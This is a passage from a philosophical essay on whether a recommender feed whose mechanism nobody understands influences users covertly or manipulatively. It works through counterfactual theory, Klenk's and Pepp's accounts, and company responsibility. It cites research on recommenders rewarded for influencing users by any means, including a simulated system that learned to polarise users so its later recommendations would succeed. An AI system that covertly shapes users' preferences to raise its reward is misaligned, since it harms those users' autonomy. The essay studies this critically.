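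Benn and Lazar's argument compares successes with failures. Suppose a company tries to manipulate 100 people by a method that works 1% of the time, and it works on one of them. If a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one, and an unlikely success is as wrong as a near-certain one, then each of the 99 unaffected people has almost as serious a complaint as someone manipulated by a method that nearly always works. That seems absurd, so Benn and Lazar conclude that an unlikely success is less wrong. Someone could instead deny that failed attempts are nearly as wrong as successful ones. Benn and Lazar also say that the damage to a person's autonomy is the same however unlikely it was. If the ordering has a large effect on 10,000 people, they have lost nearly as much even though the company would have put each user's chance of being among them at 1%.

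Benn and Lazar are more worried about what such influence does to a society. It lets a few people sway whole populations, and the suspicion that other voters are being manipulated makes it harder to deliberate with them in good faith. They also object that technology companies can find out how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess.

Elections are the clearest example of a wrong to a group. Bond and colleagues mention that George Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If a platform had shown Facebook's message only to one candidate's supporters and raised their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, it would have needed about 140,000 recipients to produce that many votes. The recipients would have little to complain about, since the message encouraged them to vote for somebody they already supported. But the electorate as a whole, including people who had never used the platform,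 would have a complaint, because a private company had decided the result by choosing whom to remind.

That platform would have picked a side on purpose. When a learned policy shifts opinions and nobody at the company knows how, it is harder to accuse anyone of using it to gain power. The company can't deliberately push opinions in one direction if it has never measured the policy's effect on them. But once it has run an experiment on political opinions, it knows which way each version of the feed moves them and can choose which version to keep.

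## Whether the disapproval test has an answer when nobody can be aware

Experiments can measure what the invented feed does to a million people, but the disapproval test concerns one person's opinion. It classifies the new ordering's influence on Ana as covert if she would object to it once fully aware of it. If full awareness includes knowing how the influence works, and nobody can know that, the test may have no answer. The argument runs as follows:

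1. Whether an influence is covert depends on what the person would think of it if they were aware of its mechanism.
2. To be aware of a mechanism, a person needs a description of it that they can grasp.
3. Some learned policies influence people through mechanisms that have no such description.
4. So there is no fact about what the person would think of these influences, and it is undefined whether they are covert.

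No published source seems to make this whole argument, so it is a reconstruction. Parts of it come from Carroll and colleagues, who suggest that how poorly people understand a system could serve as a rough measure of its covertness, which fits the first premise. They also raise the possibility that nobody could translate a machine's concepts into ours, which would support the third. They do not conclude that covertness is ever undefined. If it sometimes is undefined, a law that used the disapproval test to ban covert influence would not cover the systems that people understand least.

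### Objections to the premises

People can judge many things without knowing how they work. For example, patients knowingly took aspirin before scientists discovered its mechanism. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Under that definition, what matters is whether people know the objective, so the first premise looks too demanding.

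But aspirin doesn't change anyone's mind, and people often care how somebody changed theirs. A man may be glad that his wife talked him out of buying a motorbike, but furious if he learns that she did it by inventing a friend's accident. The first premise is therefore true of people whose opinion of an influence depends on how it works, though not of everyone. Even if the test has no answer for them, that would not show that a feed isn't manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

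The second premise leaves out ways of learning that need no description. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned to apply ideas that nobody had put into words, and Ana might likewise compare hundreds of feeds until she recognised the new ordering and decided she disliked it. She could also rely on someone else's understanding. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, points out that someone who speaks no Mandarin can learn from a trusted speaker that a Mandarin sentence is true without learning what it means. Similarly, a friend who understood the feed could tell Ana that she would hate how it works. But the friend would have to understand the mechanism, and comparing feeds would have to teach Ana something about it. The argument still works if the second premise requires some way of grasping the mechanism, rather than a description of it.

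There is little evidence for the third premise. Researchers have found many mechanisms that nobody has described, but none that humans are incapable of describing. If somebody could describe the invented feed's mechanism, then Ana could learn about it, and she has a verdict on it even though we don't know what it is. The conclusion is a serious possibility only if the mechanism is beyond human understanding, so we will suppose that it is.

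### What follows from an impossible condition

"If Ana were aware of the mechanism, she would object" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Probably the most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In a simplified version of the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out, with *A* for "Ana is aware of the mechanism" and *O* for "Ana objects",

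$$A > O \ \text{ is true if and only if } O \text{ is true in all the closest possible worlds where } A \text{ is true}$$

The closest worlds are, roughly, those most similar to the actual one. To decide whether a diner would object to the cafeteria's arrangement, we imagine that somebody explains it to her while her tastes and temperament stay the same. She would object if she does so in all the closest worlds where this happens.

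If Ana isn't aware of the mechanism in any possible world, the requirement is trivially met, just as "all the phones in this room are switched off" is true of a room with no phones. But "Ana would approve" is then true for the same reason.

Williamson explains why calling both statements false doesn't easily avoid this result. On this account, whether such a statement is true depends only on the worlds where its condition holds. If there are none, the account gives no basis for distinguishing "she would object", "she would approve" and "she would be aware", so the statements must be all true or all false. But "if Ana were aware, she would be aware" can hardly be false, so they are all true.

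This leads to a different conclusion from the argument's. Since "she would object" is true, the feed is covert by default. So is any other influence whose workings nobody could understand, including that of a tutor Ana adores who teaches her excellent French. A company could reply, just as truthfully, that she would approve. Neither Lewis nor Stalnaker was writing about manipulation, and nobody could learn anything about Ana or the feed from a test with these results.

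However, Ana's awareness may not be impossible in the relevant sense. Williamson stresses that the condition must be one that could not have held in any circumstances, not just one we know to be false. We know that thinking exists, but "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is still false, because the universe could have been lifeless and would then have had no science. Limits on human memory also seem to be ones that could have been different, since Ana could, in the widest sense, have had a memory a thousand times larger. The counterfactual may therefore have an ordinary answer, which is the main objection to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

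The test depends on a world where Ana understands the feed, and it is hard to say which one to use. In some of these worlds, the feed works in a simpler way, so she is judging a different influence. In others, the feed is the same but her mind is far more powerful, and she may care about different things. She might be no more troubled by the feed than a parent is by a toddler trying to trick them into handing over a biscuit.

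The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of problem with W. V. Quine's question of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his choice of weapons. Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that both "most" and "similar" cause general problems for accounts that appeal to the most similar worlds. The disapproval test's result is indeterminate if the more powerful versions of Ana disagree about the feed and nothing in the test's purpose favours one version over another.

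The test has an impossible condition only if it is about Ana as she is, with an ordinary human mind. The condition is then that Ana grasps the mechanism with a mind that cannot grasp it, which is a contradiction. Reading the test this way still seems reasonable, since the opinion of a far cleverer being might not be hers in any useful sense.

### Alternatives to trivial truth

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, evaluates counterfactuals with impossible conditions by considering ways things could not have been, as well as ways they could have been. Williamson takes an example from him about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians later proved that this can't be done. Most people would say that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not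 have cared. The Lewis–Stalnaker account makes "they would have cared" trivially true, but with impossible worlds it can be false, because the children would still have known nothing about Hobbes.

This helps with some users of the feed. Suppose Ben objects to any company training software to change his habits, however the software does it. Then "If Ben grasped the mechanism, he would object" seems true because of what Ben is like, and the answer about the children likewise depends on what they are like. The details of the mechanism don't matter to him, just as the details of Hobbes's proof don't matter to the children.

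Ana's case is different because her opinion depends on what she would find out. We can describe an impossible world in which she understands the mechanism and is disgusted, and another in which she understands it and laughs. Neither seems closer to the actual world. Appealing to impossible worlds therefore gives the test a definite answer for Ben but not for Ana.

On another view, which Williamson attributes to Kai von Fintel, a counterfactual presupposes that its condition is possible. If the condition is impossible, the counterfactual may be neither true nor false, just as "Ana has stopped smoking" seems to be neither if she never smoked. This is the view on which covertness would literally be undefined when nobody can be aware of the influence.

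Williamson finds it too drastic to say that such statements lack a truth value. Someone explaining how we know that whales are not fish can sensibly say "If whales were fish, they would behave quite differently", even to a listener who agrees that whales could not have been fish. He accepts only that people usually have no reason to discuss a condition they agree is impossible. We know enough about whales and fish to see the point of his example, but nobody knows anything that would favour "Ana would object" over "Ana would approve". Even if both are true, as Williamson holds, they give no reason to classify the feed one way or the other.

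### Chance and the word "would"

The test can run into trouble even when Ana could understand the mechanism. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that chance undermines claims about what would happen. His example is a coin that nobody will ever toss. If tossing it would be a truly random process, then on his view it is false that the coin would land heads and also false that it would land tails, because nothing settles which.

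Ana's reaction to an explanation of the feed might also be partly random, though Hájek does not discuss influence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she would object and a 10% chance that she would not. By Hájek's reasoning, it is false that she would object. If the disapproval test is a complete criterion, the influence is therefore not covert. This is the opposite of the default result for an impossible condition.

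Hájek argues that a high chance of objecting is not enough to establish that someone "would object", and his argument applies to the feed's million users. Suppose each has a 99% chance of objecting, independently of the others. If 99% were enough, the first user would object, the second would object, and so on, so all million would object. But we should expect about 10,000 of them not to, and the chance that all million would object is about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵.

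Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, suggests that there are basic facts about what would happen, which nobody can observe. If so, there may be a fact about how Ana would react even if her reaction would be random, and the test would have a result that we don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Hannes Leitgeb, on which a counterfactual can be true if the chance of the outcome is high enough. The drawback is that "Ana would object" and "Ben would object" can both be true while "Ana and Ben would both object" is false. That seems acceptable here because covertness comes in degrees anyway, so the test's result could be the chance that a person would object.

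The influence may also be a matter of chance. Suppose the new ordering only raises every user's chance of returning, and what each user does is truly random. Hájek's reasoning implies that, for each user who returned, it is false that they would have stayed away with the old ordering, even though about 10,000 more people came back. So nobody can truthfully complain that the new ordering made the difference to whether they returned. But every user can object to the company raising their chance of returning. For influences like this, the test should be about the change in probability.

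### When awareness spoils the influence

The test has another defect, even if Ana could understand the mechanism. Suppose the new ordering works by leaving people faintly worried that they have missed something, and the worry vanishes once they learn its cause. If Ana knew this, she wouldn't worry and might not object. The feed would then pass the test because knowing the mechanism would stop it from working, even though the real Ana doesn't know and keeps checking her phone.

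This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. Southwood explains in *Contractualism for Us as We Are* that a theory commits it when the circumstances it imagines differ from the actual ones in a way that leads to wrong verdicts about the latter. In one of his examples, a squash player named Alma is such a bad loser that she can't shake a victorious opponent's hand without punching them in the face. Suppose a theory holds that people ought to do whatever they would want to do if they were fully informed and rational. A rational Alma would not be a bad loser and would want to shake hands, so the theory implies that the actual Alma ought to shake hands, when in fact she ought to go and cool off.

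Writing assistants have shifted the opinions of people who had been warned about them, which suggests that awareness does not always disrupt an influence. But the disapproval test would be unreliable if it cleared exactly those influences that awareness does disrupt.

Southwood describes a solution by Michael Smith, in which the better-informed person serves as an adviser to the actual person instead of as an example to follow. A rational Alma, thinking about the actual Alma, would want her to stay away from her opponent. Nobody seems to have applied Smith's idea to covertness, but the test needs only a small change:

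> An influence on a person is covert if a fully aware version of that person would object to its use on their actual, unaware self.

This version also handles the surprise party case. A woman who knows all about a party can't be surprised by it, but she can be glad that her friends are planning one for her unsuspecting self.

The adviser still has to remember what it is like not to know. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes the philosopher Sobel's warning that the reasons people have because they are not ideal may "get lost or altered" when we idealise those people. For example, Ana might hate not knowing what her phone is doing to her. A fully aware Ana would not have this worry herself, so she would have to take it into account on the unaware Ana's behalf.

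We can also make the adviser too much like the actual person, a mistake Southwood calls the concessional fallacy. If the new ordering has already given Ana a taste for checking her phone, an adviser who shares that taste might approve of the ordering only because it had worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and possibly asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The first question is useful because Ana can answer it before she sees the new ordering. The adviser should therefore know about the ordering but have the preferences Ana had before it affected her.

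### The test at three levels

All these versions still require full awareness. The doubts that Carroll and colleagues raise about which kinds of ignorance matter leave room for something weaker. One could therefore run the test separately for each level of description:

> An influence is covert at a given level if the person does not know the description at that level, and a version of them who knew that description would object to the influence being used on their actual self.

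No source states the test in this form. The useful levels for the feed are its objective, its effects and its mechanism. The adviser learns about each in turn and remembers the earlier ones. The company can already describe the objective and measure at least some of the effects, so a mechanism that nobody could understand would affect the result only at the third level.

Opposite results at different levels need not contradict each other, because adding information to a counterfactual's condition can reverse its outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone would win a race if they were an Olympic athlete, would lose if they also had a broken leg, and would win if, in addition, they were racing against snails.

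Suppose Ana has not read the company's message, and the company has also discovered that the new ordering makes its users sleep ten minutes less a night on average. If she knew only the objective, she would not mind, because every café wants its customers to come back too. If she also knew about the sleep, she would object, because she already sleeps badly. Learning the mechanism could change her mind again. She would think the lost sleep worthwhile if the ordering kept people up by prompting long conversations with old friends, but not if it did so by making them uneasy.

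| Level | What the adviser would know | Would she object? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The company trained the feed to bring people back | No | Not covert |
| Effect | It raises returns by one percentage point and costs ten minutes' sleep on average | Yes | Covert |
| Mechanism, if it is old friends | The feed starts conversations that people value | No | Not covert |
| Mechanism, if it is unease | The feed leaves people worried about what they have missed | Yes, more strongly | Covert |
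| Mechanism, if no human could grasp it | Nothing more | It depends on what is missing | No definite result |

The results change once the company tells her what it knows. She then knows the objective and the measured effects, so the influence is no longer covert at either level, even though she objects to it. Her remaining complaint is about her sleep, not concealment.

A company may choose whichever level suits it. It could announce the objective, find that nobody minds, and declare that its feed is not covert. Publishing the result at every available level would make this harder, but would not help with effects that nobody has measured. If the company had never studied sleep, it would have reported only the one percentage point, and Ana would have had no objection.

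One way to treat the missing study is to say that the feed was covert at the level of effects all along and nobody knew it. Another is to count only what somebody has discovered, as Tarsney does when he asks what people would endorse. The feed would then become covert on the day the company discovered its effect on sleep, which would give the company a good reason not to look. The first approach seems better for that reason, and because the users were losing sleep either way.

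### When users disagree

Ana is only one of a million users. Suppose the company explains the new ordering's objective and measured effects to the users who got it, then surveys them and finds that 70% don't mind and 30% object. The disapproval test applies to each person separately, so before the explanation the influence could have been covert for some users and not for others. This is consistent, just as a joke can offend one guest and not another.

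The number of people the feed covertly influenced is harder to determine, because it includes only those who were influenced and would object. The survey identifies the 300,000 who object, but the experiment doesn't identify those whose behaviour changed. The numbers below cover only the influence on return visits.

If the ordering brought back 10,000 users who would otherwise have stayed away and had no effect on anyone else, then anywhere from none to all of those 10,000 could be objectors. About 3,000 would be if they objected at the same rate as everyone else. If the ordering brought back 400,000 users and drove off 390,000, it influenced 790,000 people, of whom between 90,000 and 300,000 object. And if it raised everyone's chance of returning by one percentage point, it influenced all one million users, including all 300,000 objectors. The experiment and the survey would give the same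 results in all three cases.

In the first two cases, the number is definite but unknown. In the third, the probability rose for everyone, so nobody needs to find out who was "really" affected.

Users might also object to the company using an ordering that could change their behaviour, whether or not it did, just as a person can reasonably object to a drunk driver who speeds past without hitting anyone. All million users saw the new ordering, so the company could count their objections without knowing whom it had influenced. But this tests whether people accept the risk of being influenced, and it would be strange to count a user whom the ordering never affected as a case of covert influence.

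A group's reaction can also be easier to predict than any member's. If each user independently has a 30% chance of objecting, it is almost certain that between 29.5% and 30.5% of a million users would object, although nobody can say whether Ana would. Hájek would presumably still call "between 29.5% and 30.5% would object" false, because other outcomes have a tiny chance. But the claim is surely close enough to the truth for a company choosing which feed to use.

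The company still doesn't know whose disapproval should decide the matter. If it must choose one ordering for everyone, a majority vote would let it keep the new one, but that wouldn't help the people who sleep badly. It could instead give more weight to strong objections, or let each user choose an ordering.

People may also object to an influence on somebody else. In the election example, the supporters whom the platform reminded to vote might be glad to learn of it. The disapproval test would then not classify the influence on them as covert, even if the other candidate's voters strongly objected.

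### Which result applies

The test has a clear result at a given level of description when the person can understand that description and there is good evidence of how they would react to it. It also has a clear result when the missing information would not change their reaction. Ben, for example, would object to any mechanism that changed his habits, so nobody has to discover how the feed works to know that he would object to it.

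The result is unknown when there is a fact about how the person would react but nobody has established it. The engineers may not yet have found the mechanism, or the company may have measured its effects but not asked Ana about them. Research can make an unknown result clear, at least in principle.

The test's answer is indeterminate when even complete information would leave more than one answer open. This can happen because the person's reaction would be random, unless Stefánsson is right that there are hidden facts about what would happen. It can also happen because understanding the mechanism would take a more powerful mind, and different ways of imagining that mind lead to different opinions. The test can still yield a probability when the reaction is random, but it is hard to see what a probability would refer to when the answer depends on how we imagine the mind.

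The disapproval test can have an undefined result only if the test requires knowledge of the mechanism, no human mind could understand that mechanism, the imagined person keeps a human mind, and their opinion depends on how the influence works. Even then, the result is undefined only if a counterfactual with an impossible condition can lack a truth value. On the Lewis–Stalnaker account, every such counterfactual is true, including the claim that the person would disapprove if they were aware, so the influence counts as covert regardless of anything about the person.

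For Ana, the new ordering is not covert in its objective, but it is covert in its effects until the company tells her about the lost sleep. We probably don't know whether it is covert in its mechanism, because the engineers' failure to find an explanation is only weak evidence that no human could understand one.

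## Hidden influence and merely unknown influence

Suppose Ana has now read a message from the company explaining everything it knows about the new ordering. Nobody is keeping anything from her, so it sounds odd to call the influence covert. But "hidden" can mean either that someone concealed a thing, as with a hidden microphone, or just that it is hard to find, as with a hidden valley.

Leo works in a café, and people he has served are slightly more likely to come back the next day than people his colleagues have served. He is charming, though he doesn't flatter anyone or tell good jokes, and neither he nor his customers can say why his charm works. If the feed's influence is covert because nobody understands it, Leo's seems to be covert too.

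### Is ignorance enough?

Carroll and colleagues remark that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand them so poorly. This suggests that ignorance is enough to make influence covert. One argument for this ignorance view is that Ana is no more able to consent to the influence or resist it when the engineers have never found the mechanism than when they are hiding it.

If influence counted as covert only when somebody hid it, companies would have a reason not to look for it, just as they would if only discovered effects counted. Engineers who began to suspect that the feed made people uneasy could keep its influence from counting as covert by abandoning their research.

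The difficulty is that people are unaware of so many influences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, mentions a very tall person who intimidates others without meaning to. It also notes that psychologists have traced many ordinary decisions to processes outside awareness, often without finding anything objectionable about them.

Carroll and colleagues can exclude the tall person because they define covertness by how a system is *attempting* to change someone. They can also call Leo's charm covert without calling him manipulative, since covertness is only one of their four factors of manipulation and he may not intend to influence anyone. But "covert" then means little more than "not understood", so calling the feed covert adds little to the engineers' admission that they don't understand it.

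### Must somebody be hiding something?

On the concealment view, an influence is covert only if somebody hides it or at least knows more about it than the target does. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation gives this view some support because it requires intention as well as covertness. The feed would meet their definition of "covert", which refers only to what the target notices or could easily notice. But *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also calls attempted covertness central to manipulation, and nobody at the company is trying to hide the mechanism.

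This fits the way people complain about hidden influence. Someone who feels "played" thinks another person was playing them and could have told them what was going on. Ana could make that complaint before the company sent its message, because the company knew the feed's objective and had measured its effect on return visits. She can't make it about the mechanism, because the company didn't understand it. Leo's customers also can't complain that he hid the secret of his charm, since he doesn't know it either.

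However, the company still has an advantage over Ana after telling her everything it knows. It can switch the new ordering on and off for a million people and learn within a week how it affects their evenings, while Ana has to wait to be told. If a greater ability to find things out counts as an advantage in knowledge, the feed is still covert and Leo's charm is not. That is a welcome result, but it stretches "covert" to include facts that nobody has discovered yet.

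### Klenk's case against hiddenness

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is the wrong thing to look for, because people can manipulate each other openly. In one example, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, somebody competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of their rival, praises drinking and is open about hoping for a relapse.

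Klenk adds two online cases. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. Even so, her resentment of the media and the left grows when she reads their posts.

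A defender of hiddenness could reply that something is hidden from both women. Zaire knows how advertisers chose her, but perhaps not why pictures of babies affect her when she is determined to ignore them. Marianne has only a theory about the algorithm. But if gaps like these made an influence hidden, almost every influence would be, including the father's, since his daughter can't explain how guilt works in the brain.

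Klenk also denies that being hidden is enough to make an influence manipulative. A patient may not notice what a nurse is doing during an operation, but the nurse isn't hiding anything or manipulating anyone. This example is a good reason not to infer that the feed is manipulative merely because users are unaware of its mechanism, but it doesn't show that the feed isn't covert.

Another objection, from Klenk, is that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend too much on how the target reacts, and even on luck. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car, and she realises he is appealing to her pride. If manipulation has to be hidden, he hasn't manipulated her. The requirement might also imply that victims have a duty to notice, and encourage governments to educate the public when they should be regulating companies.

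The point about luck is not very convincing. Whether a shooting is murder depends on whether the victim dies, and this seems acceptable because attempted murder is also a crime. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer and failed. The worry about policy is more serious for the feed, because no media literacy course could teach Ana to spot something the feed's own engineers can't find.

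### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. The father might have good reasons for his daughter to stay at home, but he chose guilt because it would work, not because it would help her see those reasons.

Klenk originally called such influence "careless" but prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan very carefully. One example is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects those arguments to win her the election. She counts as manipulative because she would have used any other method that worked better.

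The indifference view can also apply where nobody intends to manipulate. Klenk describes the function of YouTube's "watch next" suggestions as keeping people watching, whatever the engineers had in mind. The system doesn't choose a video because it would show someone a reason to watch. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* gives the example of software that runs A/B tests and automatically installs the winning design. A website's owner might switch it on to increase sales and, without meaning to, end up with a page that makes subscriptions very hard to cancel.

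A great advantage of this view is that it can be applied to the invented feed without knowing the mechanism. The company trained the ordering to bring people back and kept it because it worked. Neither decision depended on whether the feed gave people reasons to return, so on this view the ordering is manipulative. It remains manipulative after the company's message, because the message tells users that the company is indifferent to those reasons but doesn't make it any less indifferent.

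But the result would be the same if the new ordering worked only by starting conversations between old friends. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Klenk also acknowledges that all generative AI might count, which would make the concept useless for telling acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Similarly, if Ana's feed is manipulative in the way that most advertising is, she still doesn't know whether to mind, and would have to ask what it does to her and how.

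The view gives a better account of Leo's case. If he is friendly because he likes people, he isn't manipulative, because he isn't using his manner as a means to anything. He is manipulative if he acts charming to get bigger tips and doesn't care how the charm works on people. Whether he can explain his success makes no difference.

### Manipulation by machines without intentions

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson also want an account of manipulation that applies to machines without intentions. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people. It learns to show Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified,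 but both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not expect this, so it seems wrong to say the engineer manipulated the viewers.

For Pepp and colleagues, behaviour that influences people by bypassing their rational decision-making is manipulative only if its tendency to influence them in this way is part of the explanation for the behaviour. This condition excludes cases like that of Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making but doesn't manipulate him, because the stranger's looks have nothing to do with Daniel. The algorithm meets the condition, since it shows the videos partly because they hold people's attention in this way.

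The invented feed clearly meets part of this condition, because the company uses the new ordering for its influence. Whether that influence bypasses rational decision-making depends on the mechanism. It might if the ordering makes people uneasy, but probably doesn't if it reminds them of friends they want to talk to. The account therefore can't classify the feed until somebody knows more about how it works. Klenk's view can classify it sooner because it doesn't depend on the difference between these mechanisms, which is the difference Ana cares about.

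Leo may be a harder case for this account than Daniel's stranger. As a child he probably noticed, without thinking about it, that certain expressions made adults smile and give him biscuits, so he kept using them. His manner is then partly the result of its effect on people. If it also bypasses their rational decision-making, Leo's behaviour is manipulative, although he has never intended to manipulate anyone. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, some philosophers count charm as a form of manipulation, though one that doesn't seem to bypass rationality.

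It may help to ask separately whether anyone acts manipulatively and whether anyone is manipulated. Klenk does this in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), which argues that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, technology can manipulate people even if it can't act manipulatively. Ana might be able to complain that the feed manipulated her in this sense, but she would first have to identify the injustice.

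### Can a recommender avoid covert means?

In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They argue that recommender systems can meet this definition because developers typically train them to influence users by any means, including appeals to their biases and emotions. They say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

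A commenter on the post argued that a recommender couldn't coherently optimise against "covert" means. Anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person, the commenter said, so any line between covert and open means would be subjective or depend on arbitrary social norms. Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody has to train recommenders specifically to use covert means. He said developers don't train them to avoid such means, which might be the easiest path to reward.

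The commenter doubted that using covert means really differs from not using them, and suggested comparing a person to a bacterium, which lets things in through channels in its membrane. In this comparison, manipulation is influence that pierces the membrane instead of using the channels. Everitt pointed out that everything people see changes their brains, and that it would be hard to define a membrane that only covert information gets past. By covert influence, he roughly meant influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation.

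The commenter is right that developers can't easily penalise something they can't define. But Everitt's argument doesn't depend on a precise definition. If a delivery company pays its drivers only for speed, we can expect some dangerous driving without agreeing on where it begins. The argument gives us reason to be suspicious of feeds in general, though it doesn't show whether the invented one uses covert means.

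Ward and colleagues also describe a way to train a system without distinguishing covert from open means. The system would get no credit for results it achieves by changing users' preferences. Developers would score its choices by how well they would have done if those preferences had developed under some baseline, such as an older ordering. The system would then have no reason to try to change what people want, though it might still do so by accident.

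Without the intent, such a system would not be manipulative by their definition. It would still be covert on the ignorance view if nobody understood its remaining influence. Ward and colleagues concede that it could still produce echo chambers. The method also requires a model of how users' preferences change, which the invented company doesn't have.

### How the feed differs from Leo

One possible difference is that the company optimised the feed for a measured response. *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems* reports a simulation of how this can polarise users without anyone intending it. A program for recommending political content consistently learned to polarise its simulated users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably.

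Leo's manner may also have developed because people responded to it, but his parents' telling him off for wheedling shaped it too, as did knowing he would feel bad if he saw a customer spending her rent on cake. The feed's training counted only return visits, so it would have favoured an ordering that made people miserable over one that didn't if the miserable people came back slightly more often.

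The feed would also adapt if the new ordering stopped bringing people back, because the next round of training would replace that ordering. Leo, by contrast, would probably be just as friendly to customers who never returned. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar test for intent, based on whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on people.

Scale matters less to whether an influence is covert. A television presenter with Leo's charm might affect millions of viewers, but each would be in the same position as a customer in the café. Scale does change how much is at stake and how easily the influencer can run experiments.

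Suppose Leo's effect on return visits is also one percentage point. To detect it, the café would need about 75,000 randomly assigned customers, the same as the number of days in Ana's coin-tossing experiment. With 200 customers a day, that would take about a year. The company could divide its two million users into 26 experiments of that size and start them all at the same time.

Despite these differences, the feed's mechanism is no more hidden than Leo's. But the company has a responsibility that Leo lacks, because its training may favour harmful methods and it has the means to look for the harm.

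### When ignorance is no excuse

The invented company's engineers have tried to find the mechanism, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing. But the company is at fault if it has never checked whether the new ordering makes people lose sleep, because it could check that without knowing the mechanism.

Companies may have reasons not to check for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that publishing clear evidence of it would probably harm the company, and that outside researchers rarely get the permission they need to study platforms from within. They insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable these become. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they intend some result and are reckless about how they get it.

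Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway. A company would be reckless if its staff warned that the new ordering might keep people up at night and it released the ordering without investigating. If nobody had thought about sleep but somebody should have, the company would be negligent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could matter in this way when an AI system has no intentions of its own.

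But no company can measure everything. If it tested the new ordering for effects on a hundred outcomes and there were no real effects, the usual statistical threshold would still produce about five false alarms. The company also can't be expected to foresee every strange result. Its ignorance seems culpable only if it had some reason to suspect an effect and could have checked at a reasonable cost.

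By this standard, the company would have little excuse for missing the effect on sleep. It is well known that people use their phones in bed, and the company already records when they open the app. It could compare late-night use under the two orderings in a few minutes, and survey some users about their sleep if it found a difference. It would have a better excuse for missing a slight change in how patient people were with their children, unless users had started to complain about it.

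We could also improve the concealment view by taking culpable ignorance into account. A shopkeeper who tells a supplier "don't tell me where you got these watches" can't later claim to have hidden nothing from customers. On the revised view, an influence is covert if the influencer knows something important about it that the target doesn't, or is to blame for not knowing it. The unmeasured effect on sleep would then be covert, so the company would gain nothing by refusing to look. The mechanism would not be covert if the engineers had seriously tried to find it, and Leo's charm would not be covert either.

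A company that has made that effort must still decide whether to use an ordering it doesn't understand. Pepp and colleagues think companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing algorithms that might manipulate people, but they don't say how much precaution is appropriate. That presumably depends on who benefits. Patients who took aspirin before anyone understood how it worked were relieving their own headaches. The new ordering gives the company 10,000 more visits a day, but nobody has yet shown that it benefits Ana.

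## Known effects, consent and audits in place of a known mechanism

Like aspirin, lithium came into use before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with it since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still don't fully understand how it steadies moods, but they have measured its effects. *Long-Term Lithium Therapy for Bipolar Disorder* (Geddes, Burgess and colleagues, 2004) pooled randomised trials and found that about 40% of patients on lithium relapsed, compared with about 60% of those on a placebo. A psychiatrist can give a patient these figures, explain the risks to the kidneys and thyroid, and leave the decision to the patient.

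Lithium's effect on relapses, like the invented feed's effect on return visits, is measured across a population. If lithium never causes a relapse, then 40 of every 60 patients who stay well on it would have stayed well anyway, and none of the 60 can be sure whether the drug kept them well. We don't usually think this uncertainty prevents them from consenting to treatment.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London draws on such cases to answer some critics who think doctors shouldn't rely on AI systems whose diagnoses nobody can explain. He argues that careful tests of whether a treatment works are a better reason to trust it than theories about why it works, which are often incomplete or wrong. On this view, regulators shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation. They should ask how accurate a diagnostic program is at a particular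 task and restrict it to the tasks it has been tested on.

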